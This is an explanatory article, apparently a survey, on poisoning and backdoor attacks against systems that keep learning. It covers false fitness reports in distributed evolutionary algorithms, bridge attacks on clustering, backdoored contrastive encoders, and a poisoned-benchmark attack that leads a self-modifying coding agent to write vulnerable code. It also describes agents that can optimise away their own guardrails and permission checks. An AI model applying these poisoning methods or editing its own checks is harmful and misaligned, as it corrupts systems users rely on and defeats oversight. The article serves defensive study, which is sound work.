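# Security threats to learning systems that evolve or modify themselves

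## How learning systems change themselves, and where an attacker can reach them

Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail. The misled filter then let other malicious messages through. The attackers did not need to break into anything, because anyone can send an email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a real-world case of *poisoning*, which means influencing what a system learns from to change its later behaviour as the attacker wants.

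NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Attackers needed less control in the real cases it lists, because each system kept learning after its release and they counted on the next update to take in what they had sent. Many systems now work this way. Evolutionary algorithms breed candidate solutions, detectors retrain on live data, and AI agents rewrite their own memory, tools and code. *Contamination* is the altered behaviour or component that remains after a successful poisoning. It shows *persistence* if it survives further updates after the poisoned input is gone.

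### Four kinds of system

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good solution by breeding candidate solutions. Suppose a firm wants a timetable for its delivery vans. The program starts with a population of 100 timetables, most of them bad, and scores each for punctuality and distance driven. This score, called the *fitness*, is the program's only measure of how good a timetable is, and it determines which timetables survive and reproduce. In one common selection scheme, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent at each draw is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness, so a timetable with fitness 6 in a population with total fitness 300 has a 2% chance. The program then creates variation by splicing pairs of parents together (crossover) and changing a few entries at random (mutation). Offspring inherit most of their entries from their parents. The new population replaces the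 old one, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

Unsupervised learning works from data without labels. A program might group similar network connections, or build a profile of ordinary traffic and flag whatever lies far from it. Self-supervised learning, the method behind large language models, also needs no human labels because it takes the correct answers from the data itself. The training program hides the next word of a text, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). An attacker who can get text into the training data therefore controls both the words the model sees and the word it learns to predict, whereas with labelled data the attacker usually has to contend with whoever attaches the labels.

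Online learning updates a model as each new example or small batch arrives. Continual learning is the wider term for learning that goes on while the data or the task changes. The simplest case fits on one line. Take a detector that keeps the average $c$ of the $n$ readings it has accepted so far and raises an alarm when a new reading $x$ lies too far from $c$. If it accepts $x$, it updates the average:

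$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{x - c}{n+1}$$

Every accepted reading pulls the average a little towards itself, including any an attacker produced. Engineers often get a similar effect by retraining a whole detector at intervals. NIST describes this practice in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because the monitored signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can cause the retrained detector to miss a real attack later.

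NIST describes two more relevant real-world cases. In one, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspected malware, to make it misclassify that family. In the other, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which updated in real time from its conversations on Twitter, after less than a day in 2016. Tay is a weaker example than its fame suggests. PCWorld reported that Microsoft had not explained how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had then kept the phrases, but to the extent that Tay only parroted them, the attack had not changed what it had learned.

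Agents that edit themselves are the newest kind. An agent here is a language model together with its *scaffold*, the code, prompts and tools that let it act. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of such an agent into four parts, any of which can change: model weights, text resources such as prompts and memory, tools and skills (instructions or code stored for reuse), and the architecture that connects them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system by Zhang and colleagues, rewrites the scaffold of a coding agent over many generations but does not change its language model. It is one of three targets chosen for an attack through poisoned test tasks in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026). The kinds overlap in this system. It is also an evolutionary algorithm, because it keeps a branching tree of agent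 versions and favours high scorers as parents, and its language model is a product of self-supervised learning.

### One update rule and five steps

Lin and colleagues write the change from one version of an agent to the next as

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the present state, $\tau_t$ the record of the system's interactions during step $t$, and $r_t$ the feedback. They devised the rule for agents, but it fits the other kinds without much strain. For the timetable program, $\theta$ is the population, $\tau$ the trial of each candidate, $r$ the fitness scores, and $f$ the routine that selects, splices and mutates. For the averaging detector, $\theta$ consists of $c$ and $n$, $\tau$ is the reading $x$, $r$ is the bare fact that $x$ fell inside or outside the accepted range, and $f$ is the formula above. Conventional break-ins go after $\theta$ or $f$ directly.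 Poisoning leaves both alone and works through $\tau$ and $r$, which outsiders supply as a matter of course.

The same paper breaks the process into five steps. Bootstrap sets up the first version. The other four then repeat as the *update loop*.

| Step | Genetic algorithm | Retrained detector | Self-modifying coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Generate a first population; fix the fitness function | Train on an initial set of recordings; set the alarm threshold | Choose the language model, the first scaffold and the benchmark |
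| Propose | Splice and mutate the selected parents | Fit a new model to recent operating data | Read transcripts of past attempts, describe an improvement, write the code for it |
| Evaluate | Compute the fitness of each offspring | Measure errors on test recordings | Run the modified agent on benchmark tasks and score it |
| Commit | Offspring enter the population | The new model replaces the old one | The new version joins the tree from which later versions descend |
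| Serve | The best candidate goes into use | The detector watches live signals, which also go into store for the next retraining | The agent writes code for its users |

In the bootstrap step, builders choose what the system starts from and what people will later check it against. A *trust anchor* is a component that is assumed sound and used to check everything else. For the plant detector, it might be a set of recordings from a week when engineers know that everything ran normally. Lin and colleagues point out that if the anchors can change, or if nobody specified them properly, there is no fixed reference for detecting drift or compromise. Attackers can reach this step by tampering with a model, dataset or tool package that the builders download.

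In the same analysis, Propose is the main entry point for attackers. Any outside material that reaches the mechanism for generating changes can steer it, including tasks, user comments, tool outputs and retrieved documents. In a genetic algorithm, mutation is random, so an attacker cannot steer it with text and has to work through the fitness score or the starting population. An agent proposes changes by reading what happened and drawing a lesson from it, so the text it reads can shape the proposal directly.

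At the evaluate step, an *evaluator* (a fitness function, a benchmark, a reward or a model acting as judge) scores the candidates to determine which survive. An attacker who can influence the score can indirectly control the direction of change. Lin and colleagues add that scoring only task performance can discard safer variants even when no attacker is present. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a change proved useful from whether the system has authority to reuse it more widely, which a single score conflates. Selection in their loop uses a utility estimate and a separate authorisation condition, and it can result in no update, unlike in a detector that retrains every Sunday regardless of the week's data.

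Commit makes the chosen change durable by writing it into weights, memory, a tool library or a population. Any contamination then becomes part of the *lineage*, the chain of versions from which the present version descends, and agents that share a memory or a skill library can pass it to one another. Chen and colleagues distinguish storing a document from letting it act as an instruction, and they use the term *activation authority* for the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. A false note in an agent's memory does no harm until something lets it influence a decision.

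The harm appears when the system serves users. It may miss an attack on the plant, leak a file, or write a program with a security hole. If the system learns from use, anyone who talks to the deployed version also contributes to the next round of proposals.

### When the update rule is part of the state

In the timetable program, $f$ stays put. A programmer wrote the selection and mutation routines, and no timetable, however odd, can rewrite them. An agent that edits its own scaffold may lack this separation, because the code that proposes, scores or applies changes can sit among the files that the agent edits. The rule then depends on the state:

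$$\theta_{t+1} = f_{\theta_t}(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

If a single poisoned interaction alters $\theta_1$, and the rule with it, the altered rule $f_{\theta_1}$ still computes the next state, even when every later input is clean. That rule is not guaranteed to reverse the change. In the averaging detector, by contrast, clean readings eventually bring $c$ back towards its proper value because the formula that processes them is still correct, although recovery is slow since each reading counts for less as $n$ grows. For an agent whose rule has changed, restoring an earlier version, including its rule, is a surer remedy than clean input, but the defender has to know which version was still sound.

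Ken Thompson described the classic case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The altered compiler would plant a backdoor in another program, such as the one that handles logins, and would reinsert the whole alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Recompiling from clean source did not help, because the contaminated compiler did the recompiling. Roesner and Kohno replace the compiler with a self-modifying coding agent. They acknowledge that the parallel is loose, since Thompson's alteration works every time, while whether theirs works depends on the language model, the vulnerability, the benchmark and the details of the agent's self-improvement process.

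Lin and colleagues call the merging of the system under improvement with the mechanism that improves it *optimizer–optimizee collapse*. The agent can then optimise away any guardrail or permission check in its own architecture. They distinguish this from a milder arrangement, in which a model scores its own training data but doesn't change the judging mechanism. This distinction is not always clear, because training a model that also acts as the judge changes the judge. They also overgeneralise when they write that a self-evolving agent has no immutable anchor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, as Roesner and Kohno describe it, the language model stays the same across generations and the benchmark is external. How much of $f$ a system can edit is a design decision that varies between systems.

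### Three conditions for a self-evolving agent

Lin and colleagues use the term *self-evolving agent* only for systems whose changes meet three conditions. The changes must be directed, meaning that an explicit or implicit fitness signal steers them towards better performance. They must persist across sessions. They must also be autonomous, meaning that the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step, although people may set outer limits. This definition excludes an agent that simply appends every interaction to its memory, because its changes are not directed, and a model that developers tune with human ratings, such as InstructGPT, because its changes are not autonomous.

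The paper applies its test only to agents, and extending it to the other three kinds of learning system gives mixed results. Unsupervised and self-supervised learning fail most clearly. Prediction error directs the training, but the model has no control over that training and stops changing between sessions once developers freeze it. Online learners are directed and persistent, but engineers choose what gets updated and when, so on a strict reading they fail the test of autonomy. Most of them pass on a looser reading, which requires only that nobody approves each step. The same applies to evolutionary algorithms, which also fail on persistence unless the population carries over from one run to the next. Agents that edit themselves meet all three conditions, provided that no person approves each change.

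This boundary matters less for security than for classification. Attackers targeted Gmail's filter even though it did not decide when or what to learn. An append-only memory is also vulnerable, because the agent can retrieve a false entry repeatedly. Chen and colleagues draw a wider boundary that suits security better. They count an agent as self-evolving if its own observations, actions, feedback or execution traces update reusable state and thereby change its later behaviour. This excludes a system that only looks things up in a fixed collection. Persistence matters most for a lasting attack. Direction also gives the attacker a score to exploit, and autonomy removes the person who might have noticed the attack.

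### The vocabulary of attack

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an ordinary server, these points include network ports and login pages. For a learning system, they also include emails, sensor readings, ratings and test tasks. Lin and colleagues chart the attack surface of agents as a matrix of modules against the five steps.

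A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. In Roesner and Kohno's model, the agent starts out uncompromised. The attacker controls the benchmark, including its reward function, but cannot edit the agent or replace its language model. They want later versions of the agent to write vulnerable code on neutral tasks, meaning tasks that give no hint of the vulnerability. They might publish a benchmark that an unsuspecting developer later adopts, or circulate a doctored copy of a well-known one. The restriction on access matters when judging any result, because an attacker who could already edit the agent would not need poisoning.

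Lin and colleagues distinguish five channels of access: the ordinary user interface, outside data that the agent retrieves, the evaluation signal, the supply chain, and other agents. They argue that persistence reduces the differences between these channels, because a user who plants one input that survives selection can cause a lasting change that would otherwise have required tampering with the product before delivery. The argument depends on the input surviving selection, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

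Security analysts traditionally sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For agents, Lin and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting parameters, prompts, training data and memory from disclosure, integrity as keeping behaviour correct and in line with its intended objectives, and availability as continuing the service without degradation. They list the privacy of individual users separately, while NIST uses "privacy" for both kinds of leak. Poisoning mostly damages integrity or availability. A spam filter that lets one sender's malware through has lost integrity. NIST's example of lost availability is an attack that Nelson and colleagues designed in 2008. The attack used training emails that counted as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which made the filter reject so much good mail that it was of little use.

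*Evasion*, unlike poisoning, disguises the input and leaves the model unchanged. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study NIST summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that someone had manipulated, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. An attacker who relies on evasion has to disguise every page, whereas a poisoned detector can pass pages that nobody has disguised. NIST assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage, which works well for a model that its developers train once. In an update loop the stages alternate, so a disguised page that the detector labels "harmless" today may be part of next week's training data.

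A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a target class. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. An attacker usually has to influence both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. A test set without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

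Conventional IT security mostly aims to keep unauthorised people out and to keep software and data unaltered. A common claim is that these measures don't protect learning systems from poisoning, because the attacker sends input that anyone may send and the system then changes by its normal procedure. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience, updated in August 2026, gives this some support by describing existing frameworks and guidance as "unable to comprehensively address" machine learning attacks. That wording still allows for partial coverage, and the page also says that some of the risks are identical to those of ordinary software. The strong form of the claim, that no conventional control bears on these attacks, would be false if access control, signed datasets or change approval stopped even one of them. The weaker form is that the controls help but none of them checks what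 a permitted input will do to the next version of the system. Supporting the weaker form requires cases in which every conventional control worked as intended and the contamination got in anyway.

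## False fitness reports in evolutionary algorithms

When an evolutionary algorithm sends its candidates to other people's computers for scoring, those people can steer it by reporting false scores. A worker with a valid account can send a false score in the right format over an encrypted connection, even when access control, encryption and software signing all work as intended. False fitness reports are therefore a good first test of the claim that such controls do not cover attacks on learning systems.

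Most research that connects evolutionary algorithms with security studies them as tools for attackers. An attacker might evolve small changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it, or evolve prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into evolutionary attacks, evolutionary defences and trustworthy self-evolving systems. The third direction covers which changes a system may pass on to later versions, but none of the three covers outsiders who corrupt an evolutionary run.

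Few papers study attacks on the algorithms themselves. Most of them offer proofs or simulations, and many come from two universities. From the University of Luxembourg, *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters* (Muszynski, Varrette, Bouvry and colleagues, 2012) studies how well the algorithms tolerate malicious machines. Muszynski's doctoral thesis, *Cheating-Tolerance of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Desktop Grids* (2015), claims the first formal analysis of cheating in this area. At the University of Málaga, Carlos Cotta published three papers in 2023, two of them only a few pages long. *Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms with Adversarial Corruption* (Aboutaib and Sutton, 2025) notes that most work on distributed evolution still assumes a perfect runtime environment.

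### Selection acts on the report

A candidate $x$ has a true fitness $f(x)$, but the algorithm selects parents using only the score it receives, $\hat f(x)$. In the delivery-van example, the timetable with fitness 6 had a 2% chance of becoming a parent. If someone reports its fitness as 30, the population's total rises from 300 to 324 and the timetable's chance rises to about 9%, although the timetable itself is unchanged. Its offspring inherit its entries, so the effect can outlast the false report. The attacks considered here falsify only the report, and the fitness function is sound. They differ from cases where candidates exploit a faulty evaluator, which can happen without an attacker, and from attacks that alter the benchmark itself.

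An attacker who controls the proposals and not the scores gets much less. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) covers a related kind of search, in which a language model picks the next configuration of a machine-learning system to try and the program keeps the best one so far. When the experimenters replaced some picks with deliberately bad ones, 90.5% of the bad picks failed to beat the best configuration so far, so the search merely lost a round. The others did beat it, which means that the sabotage helped. If a clean search needs $T_{\text{sat}}$ useful rounds to come close to its ceiling and has $T$ rounds in all, it can lose roughly this share of them:

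$$p^{\star} \approx 1 - \frac{T_{\text{sat}}}{T}$$

In the experiments, $T_{\text{sat}}$ was between one and three. A 20-round search that needs three good rounds could therefore lose about 85% of its rounds. This tolerance depends on accurate scoring, because the program has to recognise bad picks.

### Scores from strangers' machines

Scoring usually takes most of the time in an evolutionary run, and each candidate's score is independent of the others. In the simplest arrangement described in *A Survey on Distributed Evolutionary Computation* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023), one central machine runs the evolution and many others compute the scores. The other machines may belong to the same laboratory, a cloud provider, or volunteers who lend idle computers through a platform such as BOINC.

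Muszynski calls malicious acts a common problem on volunteer platforms. Most cheaters want the rewards that projects offer, such as a place in a ranking, without doing the work, while a few enjoy breaking security for its own sake. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013) divides workers into malicious ones, who always return a wrong result, altruistic ones, who always return the correct result, and rational ones, who cheat when they benefit from it. Researchers in distributed computing use the term *Byzantine fault* for a failure in which a machine may return anything, including a deliberately wrong answer.

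Cotta's first study appeared in Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar's *Evo\* 2023 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (2023). A coordinator sends candidates to worker nodes, and each request returns an erroneous result with probability $p$. The coordinator cannot tell which results are erroneous, and a second request for the same candidate may produce a different answer. Cotta defines two kinds of bad node:

- A *randomizer* returns a score unrelated to the candidate. In Cotta's program this is the true fitness of some other candidate that the system evaluated earlier. It represents a worker who wants to look busy.
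- An *inverter* reflects the true score within the range of scores observed so far, so that good candidates look bad and bad ones look good. It represents a worker who wants to do damage.

For the inverter, with $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ as the lowest and highest true scores so far, the report is

$$\hat f(x) = f_{\max} - (f(x) - f_{\min})$$

### What inversion does to a tournament

In a two-way tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and selects the one with the higher reported score as a parent. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and the two candidates have true fitness 8 and 6. An inverter would report them as 2 and 4. If each report is inverted independently with probability $p$, four cases can arise.

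| Report for the 8 | Report for the 6 | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | $(1-p)^2$ | Better candidate |
| 8 | 4 | $(1-p)p$ | Better candidate |
| 2 | 6 | $p(1-p)$ | Worse candidate |
| 2 | 4 | $p^2$ | Worse candidate |

The better candidate wins with probability $(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p = 1-p$. Only the report for the 8 matters, because a report of 8 beats both possible reports for its rival and a report of 2 loses to both. The result holds for any two unequal candidates if the range stays fixed and a coin toss settles ties. The report for the candidate further from the middle of the range determines the outcome.

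At $p = 0.2$ the better candidate wins 80% of the time. At $p = 0.5$ it wins half the time, so selection is random with respect to quality. Above 0.5 the algorithm favors worse candidates.

Randomizers do less harm than inverters. If a random report is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, the 8 still beats the 6 in about 85% of tournaments at $p = 0.2$ and in 67.5% at $p = 0.5$. A random report sometimes lets the better candidate win, whereas an inverted report for the 8 always makes it lose.

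Cotta tested the inverter on two standard problems, OneMax and LeadingOnes, using 100-bit strings as candidates. The score is the number of ones in the string for OneMax and the number of ones before the first zero for LeadingOnes. For example, the string 11101111 scores 7 on OneMax and 3 on LeadingOnes. The algorithm used a population of 100 candidates, two-way tournaments and a budget of one million evaluations per run. Cotta ran the algorithm 50 times at each of eleven values of $p$ from 0 to 0.5.

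On OneMax, the best candidate that the algorithm generated was almost as good as without inverters, except at extreme values of $p$. However, getting within a given distance of the optimum took up to nearly ten times as many evaluations, and at some error rates the algorithm never came close to the optimum. On LeadingOnes, it did not consistently reach the optimum at any $p$ above zero, and results worsened as $p$ rose. The population also stayed more varied than in runs without inverters, because candidates that Cotta calls "impostors" survived on false scores.

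Cotta attributes the milder effect on OneMax to the problem's simplicity, but the inverter formula suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the best string so far scores 90 on LeadingOnes, the lowest score so far is 0, and a mutation changes the best string's first bit to zero. Its true score drops to 0, but an inverter reports 90, equal to the best score. On OneMax the same mutation only lowers the score from 90 to 89, and if the lowest score so far is 35, the inverter reports 36. Inverters on OneMax therefore mostly discard good candidates, which have many near-copies in the population, while on LeadingOnes they also promote candidates that a mutation has ruined.

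The OneMax result probably overstates how well the algorithm would work for a user. Cotta measured the best *true* fitness among all the candidates generated, which an experimenter can look up. A coordinator that has only the reported scores may generate an excellent candidate but return a worse one with a falsely high score.

An earlier study, *Distributed Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms in a Byzantine Environment* (Muszynski, Varrette and colleagues, 2015), was more optimistic. It found that algorithms in which candidates mate only with their neighbours on a grid were resilient to cheating. Cotta describes the cheating in that study as analogous to a randomizer, so its results do not conflict with Cotta's. Results on ordinary noise also do not settle whether evolutionary algorithms can withstand malicious reports. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*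 (2024) proves that two simple evolutionary algorithms with moderate populations can solve the OneMax problem about as fast with noise as without it. The noise there makes the algorithm score a slightly altered copy of the candidate, so the reported fitness usually stays near the true value, whereas Cotta points out that malicious reports have no such tendency.

### Redundant scoring and its price

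The obvious defence is to have several nodes score each candidate. If three nodes do so and the coordinator accepts the score that at least two of them return, the accepted score is false only when two or three of the reports are inverted:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is $0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$, so the worse candidate wins 10.4% of tournaments instead of 20%, but each tournament needs three votes instead of one. More votes reduce the error further only if most reports are honest.

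| Error rate of one report | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Cotta's later papers tested defences of this kind. A two-page paper, whose abstract appears in the *Publications* list of Bio4Res, a research project at Málaga, examined a simple form of redundant computation. The longer *Enhancing Evolutionary Optimization Performance Under Byzantine Fault Conditions* (2023) compared averaging with majority voting under two fault models, probably the randomizer and the inverter again. Averaging worked well under the milder model, and voting did better under the more hostile one.

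In the running example, if three nodes report 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, which makes the candidate look no better than its rival, but the majority score is 8. With randomizers, two false reports will seldom agree, so a vote may produce no majority, whereas random errors tend to cancel out in an average. Voting also requires honest nodes to return the same number. If the fitness comes from a simulation that involves chance, the coordinator has to decide how close two scores must be to count as agreement, and an attacker can falsify scores within that margin.

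### Elitism and collusion

An elitist algorithm copies its best candidates unchanged into the next population so that it cannot lose the best solution it has found. Many programs save time by copying the stored scores too. If an evaluator that inverts scores reports a candidate's fitness as 9 when it is really 1, that candidate outranks one correctly scored 8. It keeps its place until another candidate is reported above 9 or the algorithm scores it again. Until then, it can become a parent in every generation.

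If the algorithm rescores its elite every generation at $p = 0.2$, an honest report exposes the impostor after 1.25 generations on average. But rescoring also creates a 20% chance in each generation that the candidate with a true fitness of 8 is reported as a 2, which defeats the purpose of elitism. It is better for the coordinator to rescore the elite on its own machine, which then serves as a trust anchor. With five elite candidates in a population of 100, this requires about 5% more evaluations. Impostors below the elite can still breed.

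Whether elitism protects an evolutionary algorithm depends on the problem and on which messages the attacker can alter. Aboutaib and Sutton studied an adversary who corrupts candidates as they travel between machines. For an elitist algorithm on OneMax, they proved upper limits on the slow-down, which depend on the population size, the number of compromised nodes and the adversary's budget. For a version that always discards the parent, they proved that some adversaries can prevent efficient optimisation. In experiments on MaxCut, where the goal is to split a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, the version without elitism was more robust, and weak corruption sometimes even improved its results. The corrupted candidates may have acted as extra mutations.

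The voting calculation assumed that false reports occur independently. If one person instead controls 20% of a large pool of machines, and the coordinator sends each candidate to three machines at random, that person has the same 10.4% chance of controlling at least two of them. However, collusion lets the attacker choose when to cheat. The colluding machines can report honestly when they would lose the vote and return an agreed false score when they hold a majority, so none of them is ever the lone dissenter. Two colluding machines can outvote one honest machine in up to 9.6% of votes, and a reputation system that penalises disagreement would then penalise the honest one.

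The attacker can also concentrate on one favoured candidate. If ten of its near-identical offspring each go to a separate vote, the chance that the colluders control at least one vote is $1 - 0.896^{10}$, or about two thirds. In an elitist algorithm that does not rescore, one false majority can be enough for the attack to succeed. If the attacker controls more than half of the machines, extra votes help the attacker. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) reports a similar threshold for an algorithm in which a supervisor assigns a chain of tasks to workers. The algorithm finishes in linear time when fewer than half of the workers are malicious, but with high probability takes exponential time when more than half are.

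A majority of honest voters is unnecessary when a score takes little computation to check. *Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) describes a distributed search based on this idea. Each worker makes random changes to a shared model until it finds one that improves the model, which may take many attempts. It then sends the others the score and the random seed that generated the change, which together take less than 16 bytes. Any other worker can regenerate the change from the seed, run the modified model once and compare the score. In a batch of 100 candidates, checking the claimed winner adds one evaluation, while three-way voting would add 200.

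The method requires every worker to have all the training data and every machine to give the same candidate the same score. Volunteer projects may not meet these requirements, and the second rules out fitness measured by a wind-tunnel test or a human rating. In a system where the coordinator hands out the candidates, checking only the winners would also miss falsely low scores, so a node could eliminate a good candidate by reporting its score of 8 as a 2.

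These defences complicate the case against conventional security because Kucharavy and colleagues built their method on replication and agreement protocols, which are established tools of distributed computing. Engineers still have to apply these tools to the fitness score, which an ordinary login system would accept as routine data.

### Migrants and seed populations

An attacker can also put candidates into the population. In the *island model*, several sub-populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few candidates. In one scheme that Chen, Wei and colleagues describe, the best candidate on the sending island replaces the worst one on the receiving island, so whoever controls one island can always place a candidate on its neighbours. If the candidate's score is sent with it, a false score takes effect without a vote. The receiving island can prevent this by scoring all arrivals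 itself.

A single migrant can have a large effect. The largest set-up in *Evolvable Agents, a Fine Grained Approach for Distributed Evolutionary Computing* (Laredo, Castillo and colleagues, 2008) had eight islands of 64 candidates each, which exchanged one migrant every 25 to 100 generations. Under two-way tournaments alone, copies of one top-scoring migrant would fill roughly 98% of such an island within eight generations. Crossover and mutation slow this by breaking the migrant up, but it has at least 25 generations to spread before the next one arrives.

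Laredo and colleagues compared the islands with a design that has no central coordinator. Each node breeds from its own candidates and those sent by other nodes, scores the offspring itself, and replaces a candidate only with a better one. A worthless parent from another node therefore wastes little more than one evaluation. Muszynski analysed this design combined with Newscast, a protocol that nodes use to find one another, and concluded that cheaters could affect the evolution only by tampering with the connections between machines. This was a serious weakness, because a handful of unsophisticated cheaters could split the network and defeat the protocol. Muszynski's thesis also proposes countermeasures.

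Other evidence about contaminated populations is scarce. In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) manipulated the data of an evolved team of cooperating agents and looked for traces of the manipulation in the team's strategy. They could identify inefficient cooperation once the poisoning exceeded 10%. Their method detects a loss of performance, which a careful attacker may avoid causing.

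An attacker can plant a harmful candidate in the seed population, because programmers often start a run from last year's solution or from published examples instead of random candidates. If the scores are accurate, a planted candidate that performs badly soon dies out, so the attacker needs one that performs well but has a harmful property that the fitness function does not measure. In the delivery example, this could be a punctual, economical timetable that leaves a loaded van unattended at the same place every evening. Selection would favour the timetable, and some of its descendants would inherit the unattended stop. Rescoring and voting would not remove it, because every honest node would report the same high score.

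## Poisoning systems that learn from unlabelled data too large to inspect

The owner of an evolutionary run can score a suspicious candidate again, but unlabelled data offers no such check. In a labelled dataset, a reviewer who finds a picture of a dog marked "cat" knows that something is wrong, but without labels there is no such mismatch to find. Size is a separate weakness, because language models train on billions of documents and people can read only a tiny share of them. An analyst can look at all 100 points in a small clustering problem and still not know which ones an attacker added, while a web-scale collection may contain openly malicious text that nobody ever reads.

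### Bridges between clusters

Clustering sorts unlabelled items into groups by similarity. One standard method, single linkage, starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest, until every remaining gap exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose six malware samples lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on some scale, and the limit is 2.5. The program finds two families, because the gap between 2 and 8 exceeds the limit. An attacker then submits two samples at 4 and 6. No gap is now wider than 2, so all eight samples form one family. The attacker has not changed the original samples, and the program has no labels to mark the new ones as false.

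Biggio and colleagues presented bridge attacks of this kind in 2013, in work now available as *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018). For $k$ clusters, their method considers $k-1$ possible bridges and estimates the damage from each by assuming that the two clusters it connects will merge. In one test on artificial data with four clusters, the clustering program could choose a new number of clusters, from 2 to 50, after each insertion. When the attacker's 20 points made up 20% of the data, the program found about 7 to 14 clusters, depending on the attack method.

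The small example suggests how bridges can increase the number of clusters. If the program lowers its limit below 2 to break the bridge, the samples at 4 and 6 become two extra clusters, and any genuine family with equally wide gaps splits too. The researchers also tested the attack on malware samples with 5% poisoning and on handwritten digits with 1%. In 2020, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the program works. Their attacker only submits data, observes the resulting clusters and searches for small changes that disrupt them.

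Newer clustering systems learn their own measure of similarity, and an attacker can exploit this to plant a backdoor. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, such as a crop and a recoloured version, and trains the model to give both copies similar *representations*, the lists of numbers it uses to encode them. A pattern that survives the cropping and recolouring appears in both copies, so the model learns to treat it as a meaningful feature. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, used this to link a trigger pattern to one region of the representation space. A second training objective, which pushes both copies into the same cluster, strengthened the link. When the attacker put the trigger on an image from another group, the model tended to assign that image to the wrong cluster.

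Unlike bridges, which distort the grouping for everyone, this backdoor leaves the clustering of clean images largely intact. The damage varied across the three image collections that Zhou and colleagues used. As a defence, they trained a new model to imitate the poisoned one on a small set of clean images, a technique called distillation. This recovered much of the clustering quality but did not fully remove the backdoor. An attacker who expects distillation might be able to build a backdoor that survives it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that Ge and colleagues designed one for image classifiers in 2021.

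### Encoders that pass on a fault

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a representation. Training one takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers download an encoder and add a small classifier for their own task. If $E$ is the encoder and $g_i$ the classifier for task $i$, the prediction for an image $x$ is $g_i(E(x))$. Suppose a backdoor gives any image with the trigger $t$ the representation of a truck. Then, for every task,

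$$g_i(E(x+t)) \approx g_i(E(\text{truck}))$$

The classifier $g_i$ may have learned from flawless labelled data, but it learned only how to use representations, and the fault is in the earlier step that produces them.

According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Carlini and Terzis first showed that poisoned data can plant such a backdoor through contrastive learning. In a second attack, BadEncoder, the attacker changes a trained encoder's weights directly. This requires no access to anyone's training data, but the attacker has to get developers to use the altered copy. A digital signature would expose a copy altered after publication, but it would not help if the publisher was the attacker or had unknowingly trained on poisoned images. Inspecting the images would not always help either. Early attacks on unlabelled data used visible patches, but *FIDA* (2026) describes a later trigger that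 people cannot see and that survives the alterations made during training.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tested whether a backdoor in an encoder affects the various tasks the encoder is later used for. The experimenters used BadEncoder on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and chose "truck" as the target. The attack worked on several later tasks even though the attacker had not tailored it to any of them. Two of the tasks had no truck category, so the experimenters added truck images to their training sets. Every classifier built on the encoder inherits the false representation, but the attacker gets a predictable error only where the later task has a matching category. In separate tests, one existing defence removed backdoors aimed at two tasks but failed on a third, the recognition of house numbers.

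Developers often cannot see an encoder's training data, so recent defences look for triggers while the encoder is in use. *DEFUSE* (2026) reconstructs an image from its representation and checks whether the reconstruction matches the original in meaning. A road sign whose representation yields a picture of a truck is suspect. The method has to trust public image generators and encoders, which someone could also have poisoned. Other detectors look for unusual representations, but *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that their success depends heavily on comparison images that resemble the encoder's training data.

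### Changing a dataset between listing and download

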